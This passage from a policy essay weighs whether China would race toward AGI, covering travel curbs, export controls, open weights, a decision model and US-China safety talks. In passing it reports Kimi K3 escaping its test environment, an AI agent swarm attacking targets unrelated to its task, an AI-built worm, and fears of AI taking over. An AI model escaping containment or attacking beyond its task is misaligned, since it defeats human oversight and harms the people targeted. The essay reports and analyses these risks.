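After DeepSeek released R1, the government of Zhejiang province, where the company is based, reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders. It also told headhunters not to approach the company's staff. Some employees handed in their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. Officials told leading AI researchers at other companies to avoid the United States.

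In 2026 the advice became a requirement. Selected founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now need approval before travelling abroad, Bloomberg reported in May (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, The Straits Times). The state has long required this of nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies, but seldom of people in private firms. Officials choose individuals by their importance to the country, regardless of rank. By late September the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, according to a later Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

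The restrictions burden both engineers and their employers. Bloomberg noted that they could make recruiting harder and might push ambitious engineers to emigrate early, before they become important enough for the list. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told ACS that China had done well at bringing talent home but that these might now be "one way journeys". The restrictions make more sense as protection against leaks than against dissent, since officials choose people for what they know about AI.

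In December 2025, Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, a maker of AI agents that had moved from China to Singapore. China's commerce ministry reviewed the deal, the country's economic planners then led a security review, and Beijing made Meta undo the purchase. During the investigation, the authorities reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China. Beijing later moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies.

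Meta lost Manus and the founders lost their sale, but the decision may hurt future start-ups more. Investors who can't hope to sell to an American buyer will pay less for a share, and moving to Singapore no longer looks like a way to avoid Chinese review. The planners led the review, which is striking because their main job is growth and they would normally have the most reason to welcome foreign money. October's registration rule, which also covers foreign takeovers, turns the Manus decision into a general procedure, as ChinaTalk points out.

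### Weights that nobody can recall

Beijing has been much more relaxed about open weights. Chinese developers have published strong models every few months since R1. Officials can stop a release, though they can't recall one. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, therefore concludes that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

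China gains a good deal from releasing open weights. By March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, Luong reports. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Rakuten AI 3.0, a partly government-funded model that was Japan's largest when it came out, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Qwen. Open weights also suit start-ups without enough chips, because customers run the models on their own machines.

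Webster doubts that officials worry about dissidents running uncensored copies of models at home, though a Party that put political security first might be expected to. Anyone who wants to reach large numbers of people in China has to use platforms that check identities and monitor posts. The strongest models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and they keep some of their political training when people download them. Singer and Sheehan add that a chatbot talks to one person at a time, so a slip about Tiananmen does much less damage than a post that goes viral.

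If they are right, Beijing thinks its tolerance gives up very little political control, so the tolerance doesn't show that it would sacrifice control for power. The tolerance is better evidence of how Beijing weighs cyber risk. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Webster thought this kind of danger was the more likely reason for a future clampdown.

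On 8 July 2026, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Nine days later Xi encouraged open source at the conference in Shanghai, which some people took as a decision in favour of open weights. But Xinhua reported that he also said in the speech that AI must always remain under human control, and Webster thinks Beijing hadn't yet decided.

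Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, also by Webster, suggested watching for labs that stop publishing their best models and for open models with government-required limits. Something like both had happened by November, though it isn't clear that the government required either. Alibaba had already kept its best model closed in April, apparently for business reasons.

### The response to models that can hack

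American models did much to change attitudes in Beijing. According to the Reuters report, concern about Anthropic's Mythos strengthened the case for guarding Chinese AI more closely. In September a small team in California said it had used AI to build a worm that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, which much of China uses for messages and payments. Chen's article on AI security appeared around the same time.

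The MSS had started with the connections between users and models. In June it warned that "AI relay stations", gateways that give access to several models at once, posed risks to cybersecurity, data and national security, according to MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026). A gateway can help a Chinese user evade the rules and reach a foreign model, and can also send the user's secrets abroad. In September the CAC was reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' questions to Claude. If the two companies were collecting Claude's answers for distillation, the CAC was interfering with a practice that helps Chinese labs catch up. But it was also protecting Chinese data from an American company, so this case doesn't separate the motives well.

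The draft export controls of 16 October went further. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), they would ban the export of AI that writes adaptive malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The ban would also cover high-performance agents used in such systems, and models trained on what the state classes as "core data". Tools that find software flaws would need a licence if they met certain benchmarks.

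So would the weights and source code of any model that passed one of three thresholds:

- at least 10²⁶ operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten for performance, safety, usage or a similar measure

On 20 October, ChinaTalk counted no released Chinese models above the first threshold and four above the second. The third is loose enough that officials could apply it to almost any successful model. Alibaba has the most to lose from the size limit, because in September it announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Companies would need a licence to put a covered model on someone else's servers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through an app or an API.

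The draft leaves developers wide room to release open weights. It exempts technology that is already public and provides for automatic licences for some open-source exports, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concluded that Beijing was showing it could cut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal.

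The commerce ministry said the export curbs were meant to prevent attacks by non-state groups and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Experts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the aim was to stop core technologies from leaving the country. The experts' explanation fits the text of the rule better, because an export rule doesn't stop a Chinese lab from building an attack tool or selling it to the PLA. If the government's main worry were AI escaping human control, it would have more reason to regulate what labs build at home.

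One entry in the draft may be about political security. It would require licences for high-quality translation of Chinese and of China's minority languages, which ChinaTalk found surprising and classed as a control meant to protect the state. Beijing may fear that foreign agencies would use such tools to eavesdrop, or that activists abroad would use them to reach Tibetans and Uyghurs. Either way, the restriction would hardly affect the leading labs.

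Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that developers had begun to adjust by mid-November. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive cyber skills and better defensive ones, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its flagship. The draft ban may not be the only reason. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that models would soon be able to do real harm in cyberattacks and biology, and American companies were restricting their own models too. The Chinese companies removed abilities only from the models they released, so they or the state could still keep a more dangerous version at home.

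### Three hypotheses against the cases

The cases can help show whether Beijing puts political security first, puts external security first, or shifts the balance between them as its view of the gap changes.

| Case | Who bore the cost | Political security first | External security first | Balance shifts with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ban on the H200, January 2026, eased from July | AI labs | No | Partly: strength later at the expense of strength now | Partly: eased when labs ran short |
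| Travel limits, 2025–26 | Engineers and employers | Weakly | Yes | Yes |
| Manus sale reversed, 2026 | Founders, investors and Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open weights tolerated, 2025–26 | Victims of misuse | No, though officials see little political risk | Yes, through influence abroad | No: control should have tightened sooner |
| Gateways and queries to Claude, June–September 2026 | Users and labs | Partly | Partly | Unclear |
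| Draft export controls, October 2026 | Labs with the largest models | Only on minority languages | Yes | Yes |

The external security hypothesis fits Beijing's choices best, though Nvidia's H200 chip is the case it explains least well. A state that only wanted the strongest AI as soon as possible would have bought every chip Nvidia could deliver, and Beijing did not. Protecting Huawei was partly ordinary industrial policy, which none of the three hypotheses covers.

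The timing of Beijing's restrictions fits the idea that it tightens control as it grows more confident. DeepSeek's staff came under restrictions soon after R1, and the draft export controls followed a summer in which Chinese models gained ground. But in the same week of July 2026, Beijing was reportedly considering both limits on foreign access to its best models and an exception for American chips. Those two moves are hard to explain if policy follows one general feeling of strength or weakness. They make more sense if officials judge each technology separately, protecting models because China is nearly level and buying chips because it is behind. This is a reasonable amendment to Singer and Sheehan's account, and a state trying to become stronger against its rivals would behave the same way.

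These cases probably understate how much political security matters to Beijing. Outsiders rarely hear about a project that censors kill early, whereas Reuters and Bloomberg can find out about chip orders and travel bans. None of the cases forced Beijing to decide whether to allow a model that was both very useful and politically dangerous. The best evidence that Beijing puts politics first is the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, when the leadership accepted enormous losses to control private companies. But AI labs weren't its main targets, and it ended when the leadership felt that China was behind.

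### Whether the Party would build something it couldn't control

Beijing might still stop short of AGI because it fears losing control. AGI might not obey its owners, and a Party that tolerates no rival centre of power would be foolish to create one. On this argument, the Party would hold Chinese labs back harder as they came closer to AGI. Xi's speech in Shanghai offers some support, since he ended it by calling for better measures against loss of control. Sheehan notes that "control" in the speech means more than stopping a rogue AI, but it would surely include that.

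However, wanting control isn't enough to make a government stop developing stronger AI. American developers also want AI that people can control, and they keep training stronger models because they expect to manage the danger. The argument holds only if China's leaders believe they could not manage it.

Brian Tse, who heads the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, told AFP in a September 2026 report carried by Hürriyet Daily News that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology, "not a 'god-in-a-box'". Tse said AI is closer to electricity or the car, hugely useful and "ultimately manageable through regulation". Leaders who think this way have no special reason to race for AGI or to avoid it. A sceptic who uses Tse's description to argue that China isn't racing can't also assume that the Party's fear of AGI will stop China later.

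The leaders could also be overestimating how manageable AI is. Singer and Sheehan see growing confidence in Beijing that regulators can control what models say, and the registration figures support this. But testing a model's political answers reveals little about what an agent will do with network access. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of its testing environment, though it didn't try to attack other companies. Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology fund, told AFP that safety problems in China don't "get litigated or go viral" as they do in America. If he is right, senior officials may be slow to learn about the worst problems.

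China could also end up with an uncontrollable AI system without anyone deciding to build one. A lab could release a slightly more capable agent every few months, each one could pass its review, and the Party might notice the danger only after its factories and ministries depended on the agents.

The Party's fear of AI might grow in time to prevent this. Tse said that jumps in ability, alarming incidents and the automation of AI development had already pushed AI up Beijing's list of priorities. But a frightened Party could respond by taking over the strongest labs instead of stopping them. It kept nuclear weapons under tight command rather than give them up over the risk that a general might misuse them. Foreigners who warn Beijing about AGI also face distrust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that China worries that talk of security is a way to hold back its technology.

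## What a developer should infer and do when Beijing's aims are uncertain

Even if all five of Amodei's premises are true, whether an American developer should hurry or slow down still depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do and on whether the developer's choice would change Beijing's.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer must either race or slow down without knowing whether Beijing will race. The losses below are invented numbers that stand for harm of any kind. If the developer slows down and Beijing races, the loss is L = 50. If the developer slows down and Beijing doesn't race, there is no loss. If the developer races, the loss is R = 20 whatever Beijing does, because hurried work makes a serious accident more likely.

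If p is the probability that Beijing races, slowing down has an expected loss of 50p, while racing has a loss of 20. Slowing down is better when p is below R/L = 20/50, or 0.4.

The calculation so far assumes that the developer can't affect Beijing's choice. Suppose instead that racing has an 80% chance of provoking Beijing to race harder than it otherwise would, and that this adds 30 to the harm. Racing now has an expected harm of 20 + 0.8 × 30 = 44. Slowing down has an expected harm of 50p, where p is the probability that Beijing will race, so it is better when p is below 0.88. A developer who is 80% sure that Beijing will race should therefore slow down under this assumption, but speed up if it can't affect Beijing's choice.

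| Chance that racing provokes Beijing | Expected cost of racing | Slowing down is better when p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 27.5 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 35 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 44 | 0.88 |

In 2023, Amodei gave reasons to think Beijing might pursue AGI, which bear only on p. He did not address how Beijing would react to American companies' actions. Someone who accepted all his premises and put p at 0.6 would still need to know whether the chance of provoking Beijing was above or below a third.

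The example also treats the developer as the whole country. If Anthropic slowed down and OpenAI didn't, America would keep most of its lead, so the national loss would be small even if Anthropic lost a lot of money. The benefits would be small too, since OpenAI could still have an accident or alarm Beijing. Chinese competition is therefore a much stronger argument against a slowdown by the whole American industry than against one by a single company.

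### The security dilemma

The reaction in the second case illustrates the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps lead another to arm, leaving both worse off even if neither wants a fight. Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article is the standard account, thought the problem was worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A model that finds software flaws is hard to classify as either defensive or offensive. The makers of Firefox used Anthropic's Mythos to repair their browser, while Chen Yixin of the MSS saw it as a threat to Chinese networks.

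Some critics say Americans who talk about a race have helped to start one. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general worry about the misuse of AI in 2021 and 2022 became a worry about China in particular. Washington then set out to help American companies reach AGI and slow China down, beginning with the export controls of October 2022. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the result a self-fulfilling cycle in which competitive talk justifies the behaviour that makes everyone insecure.

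The charge is easier to support for American actions than for American talk. Chen's complaints in the article were about export controls and models that can hack, and Beijing would have noticed both without any speeches about an AI race. Talk may still matter indirectly by making export controls popular in Washington.

A security dilemma also exists only if both sides would prefer stopping to winning. Restraint might reassure China's leaders if they want AGI because they fear an American one, but it would help them dominate other countries if that is their aim. Either motive could produce the same chip orders and speeches, so a developer can't tell from Beijing's conduct so far which response is right.

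Opponents of restraint usually argue that a wrong guess may be irreversible. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American development would hand AI's power to adversaries. If AI speeds up AI research enough, a country that falls behind might never catch up. That possibility makes L larger in the worked example. If L is 200 instead of 50, slowing down is better only when p is below 0.1, or below 0.22 if racing is likely to provoke Beijing.

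But accidents can be irreversible too. Abiri argues that nobody could recall, patch or contain a misaligned AGI after its release. If R rises from 20 to 80, matching the fourfold rise in L, the first threshold returns to 0.4. Irreversibility therefore supports neither side without an estimate of which disaster is more likely or would be worse.

A developer should also consider which mistake it could correct. If it slows down and then learns that Beijing is racing, it can speed up again with the chips, staff and models it kept, provided that its lead has lasted until then. If it races, it can slow down later, but it can't cancel a Chinese programme that its racing provoked.

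### Why a developer may guess wrong

AI companies have a financial interest in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public while advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Anthropic had filed a draft of the offering in early June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Karpf's objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a competitor still shouldn't set the pace for everyone.

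The bias can go either way. A company that wants fewer rules gains if officials think China is about to overtake America. In a 2025 document quoted by Abiri, OpenAI warned the US government about a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and also argued against state-level AI rules. A company already ahead gains from a slowdown that preserves everyone's position and from chip controls that hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic's interest is a reason to check its estimate of p, but not to assume that the estimate is too high. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

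Developers without close access to Chinese sources will estimate Beijing's aims less accurately. Amodei has said that he is not an expert on China, and even experts can't attend the meetings where Beijing decides policy. Abiri notes that scholars have to infer Beijing's intentions from public statements and successive revisions of its rules.

Even scholars who work in China can read too much into Chinese sources. Abiri, who teaches at Peking University, writes that Party leaders present AI as a zero-sum contest for national survival. The evidence is mainly Xi's two speeches to the Politburo, a Chinese ambassador's complaints about "technological hegemony", and a scientist's article about competition between major powers. These sources treat AI as strategically important, but none of the quoted passages mentions national survival, and the official headline on Xi's 2025 speech stressed applications.

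A third source of error is what intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging, assuming that a rival thinks as you do. A person who expects AGI soon, and expects it to decide everything, may assume that the Politburo does too. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, made a similar complaint in a Global Times article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi Xijia, 2026), saying Americans assume that "other countries will do to them what they would do to others". The complaint has some force, though Zhou was attributing one way of thinking to an entire country. Mirror-imaging can also make people too hopeful, if they assume that Beijing fears losing control of AI for the same reasons they do.

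Another shortcut is to infer what China would do abroad from how the Party rules at home. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarian rule is an internal characteristic and doesn't by itself make a country a threat to others. That is correct, but a large Chinese lead could still be dangerous, because a government with few checks on its power could use it to do a lot of damage if it chose to.

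### The call to "pace the frontier"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei asked the industry to slow down for two reasons. First, AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

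Amodei thought that the proposals for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now there was plenty to study, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
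2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The essay says that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, but that slowing AI down globally will require China's cooperation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted to prevent China from overtaking America during a slowdown by keeping restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models better against theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation.

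In the worked example, chip controls are meant to reduce L, because America loses less by slowing down when China is further behind. But they could also provoke Beijing and make the cooperation in the third step harder to get. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society made this point to NPR, in a report carried by KPBS. If Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting China's computing power, Lee asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

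Alberto argues in the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western lead. That is too optimistic if China is about three months behind, as Raschka estimates. If American developers worked at half speed while Chinese developers continued at full speed, a three-month lead would be gone in six months. The lead would last longer if Chinese labs depend on copying American advances, because a slowdown would leave them less to copy, or if American companies have much better unreleased models. Even so, gaining the one or two years Amodei hoped for would probably require a longer lead or Chinese restraint.

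Amodei published a sequel in November. It calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. It proposes a law with five main elements, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and again calls for both safety talks with China and "holding the line on export controls". Amodei also admits that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices but "also accelerates the field". Beijing may therefore react to an American company's pace, among other things, a possibility the 2023 argument ignored.

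### How Beijing and Washington replied

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the September essay two days later, saying that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. The commerce ministry responded to accusations that three US security agencies had made a few days before the essay. It called their claims about distillation groundless, said that many AI companies use the method, and accused the United States of seeking to monopolize the industry.

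The Global Times was much harsher. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to curb China's AI and keep the country out of global governance, according to Laurie Chen's Reuters report, *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. The editorial also warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. In Qi Xijia's article, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running."

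None of these replies shows whether China would slow down if America did. A government would reject an American plan that combined a slowdown with chip controls whether it intended to race or wanted a fair agreement. A proposal without the chip controls would have been a better but riskier test of Beijing's aims.

Washington didn't accept the plan either. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported Amodei, but Trump said America was ahead and should stay there, "because whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China.

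### The talks of autumn 2026

Before the September summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said US and Chinese officials had discussed a formal way to communicate about narrower dangers, such as uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026).

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Before the meeting, Trump had said that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi publicly called for AI to remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*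 (2026).

The agreement had little detail. The White House didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover, or what each side would have to tell the other, as the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) pointed out.

The "super intelligence" in the dialogue's title is not evidence that the Politburo now expects superintelligence, since the wording is more American than Chinese. Trump prefers it to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but continued to say "artificial intelligence" in its own statement.

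On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would be useful whether or not either country was racing, which may be why the two governments could agree on them.

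Six days later the US Commerce Department issued its rule on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that both Chinese ministries objected and that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen went ahead on 19 November, and Xi greeted Trump at the airport with a hug. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* quotes an economist who thought Beijing was relying on its relationship with Trump to stop further controls.

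AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's account of the meeting. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. China's official news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported both versions and added that the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips.

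The talks show that Beijing will discuss AI safety even during a dispute with Washington over chips, so chip controls haven't ruled out all cooperation. But neither government has publicly agreed to train weaker models, train them more slowly or let the other inspect a data centre. The talks are therefore little evidence of whether China would join the slowdown Amodei wants.

### Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory

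Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, make a much bolder proposal, arguing that the closer a dangerous race is, the stronger the case for calling it off. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner with half a mile to go may sensibly keep running if the opponent hasn't started, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race. DeepSeek's success made America's position more like that of the runners at the starting line, though Goldstein and Salib doubted that China had caught up.

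Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that each step ahead in an AI race is worth more than the one before. A country whose AI is 5% better might gain 5% more of the world's output, while a 10% lead might gain it 20% more. They reply that two evenly matched competitors are on the flattest part of this curve, where extra effort gains the least and the rival can easily match it.

This reply is weak because the first steps also lead to the later, more valuable ones. In 1987, the economists Christopher Harris and John Vickers showed in a model of research races that competitors try harder as the gap between them narrows. A truce would then save both sides the most effort when they are level, but they wouldn't slow down without one. By the same reasoning, a clear leader has good grounds to keep racing, and some Americans may think a lead of a few months is enough to justify doing so.

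Goldstein and Salib's truce would be a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive and equal control for the two governments. As long as the laboratory stayed at the frontier, both countries would get the most powerful AI at the same time, and neither would have a reason to attack before the other pulled ahead. As a model for preventing secret racing, they point to inspections under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, which worked for years before relations collapsed. They also argue that the strongest systems need huge industrial sites that are hard to hide, and that inspectors would only have to watch the best models.

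A large data centre is hard to hide, but its purpose is easy to conceal because the same chips can serve millions of customers or train one secret model. The jointly owned laboratory would also have to stay ahead of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and recruit Chinese researchers who now need permission to travel. Its two owners would disagree about what its model should say about Taiwan.

Anthropic would object to equal control in principle. Its *2028* paper argues that democracies must lead because the leaders in AI can shape the rules for everyone else. Goldstein and Salib answer that a race doesn't guarantee a democratic victory, and that even the expectation of such a victory could start a war.

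The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes a less ambitious starting point, a United Nations process on verification that draws on arms control and uses inspection methods designed for countries that don't trust each other. This seems much more achievable than a joint laboratory because neither government would have to share its best models, though someone would still have to invent the inspection methods.

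### "Mutually Assured Deregulation"

Abiri's article is about whether removing safety rules would help a country win the AI race, not whether the race is real. Removing them would make sense only if three assumptions were all true: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that the rules slow developers down significantly, and that arriving first adds more security than rushing takes away.

Abiri disputes the first assumption by citing a popular chatbot ranking on which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though America had about ten times as much AI computing power and, in 2024, nearly twelve times as much private investment. Knowledge spreads through published weights, research papers and people who change jobs.

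One reply is that a short lead could still be decisive if AI does the research. But if America's lead would be short-lived, China's probably would be too. Someone who thinks leads disappear within months should worry less about slowing down, because America could catch up again. The strongest argument for racing depends on leads lasting, and nobody has yet shown that they do.

Chinese developers have to pass detailed content tests and have still stayed within months of the frontier, which gives some support to Abiri's doubts about the second assumption. But this helps the case for testing and audits more than the case for a slowdown. The finding that sensible rules slow developers only a little doesn't apply to Amodei's speed limit, which is meant to slow them down.

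On the third assumption, Abiri answers three arguments for racing:

- **Democracies should get AGI first and give it good values.** Abiri replies that others could steal or copy the model and remove its safeguards. This is a strong answer where weights leak, but a company that protects them well has less to fear.
- **Safety researchers need the most advanced models.** Abiri replies that researchers already have models that deceive people and still don't understand why. Amodei's September essay supports both sides here, since models had to become capable before they were worth studying, and researchers now need time to study them.
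- **The leader's advantages grow while everyone shares its safety discoveries.** Abiri replies that the treaty on chemical weapons restrained offensive programmes without stopping research on defence. The comparison is weak, because armies found chemical weapons much easier to give up than they would find AI.

### Deciding before the answer is known

Some measures make sense whatever Beijing wants. Outside evaluators can catch an unsafe system before it does damage, and could later help prove to China that an American slowdown was real. Protecting model weights better makes it less likely that a slowdown would benefit someone who steals them. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also includes faster work on verification technology, to give countries that distrust each other more ways to reach an agreement.

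One recommendation on the same list is to extend America's lead over China to gain time and bargaining power. Calling this low-regret is odd, because its value depends on how strongly Beijing reacts. A developer that lobbies for chip controls should estimate both how many months of lead they would add and how Beijing would react. It should also disclose how much money it would make from the controls.

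A developer that slows down should start with AI that improves AI, where the accident risk is greatest, and should publish the conditions under which it would speed up again. One condition could be that a Chinese laboratory uses a very large cluster for a single model for months. If the developer can't detect that before its lead runs out, it should help build a way to do so before it slows down much. It should also ask people who read Chinese official texts and don't own the developer's shares to write down what they would expect to see if Beijing weren't racing.

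Developers can also be more careful about what they say. The possibility that Beijing will seek AGI is reason enough to protect weights and watch data centres. The claim that Beijing will race by default goes further and has less support, and it may help push Beijing to race if Chinese officials take it as a statement of American plans.

The new incident channel could provide some of the missing evidence. American developers would have reason to expect more from an agreement if an AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and Beijing told Washington within days, and less if Washington learned of the escape months later from a security company.
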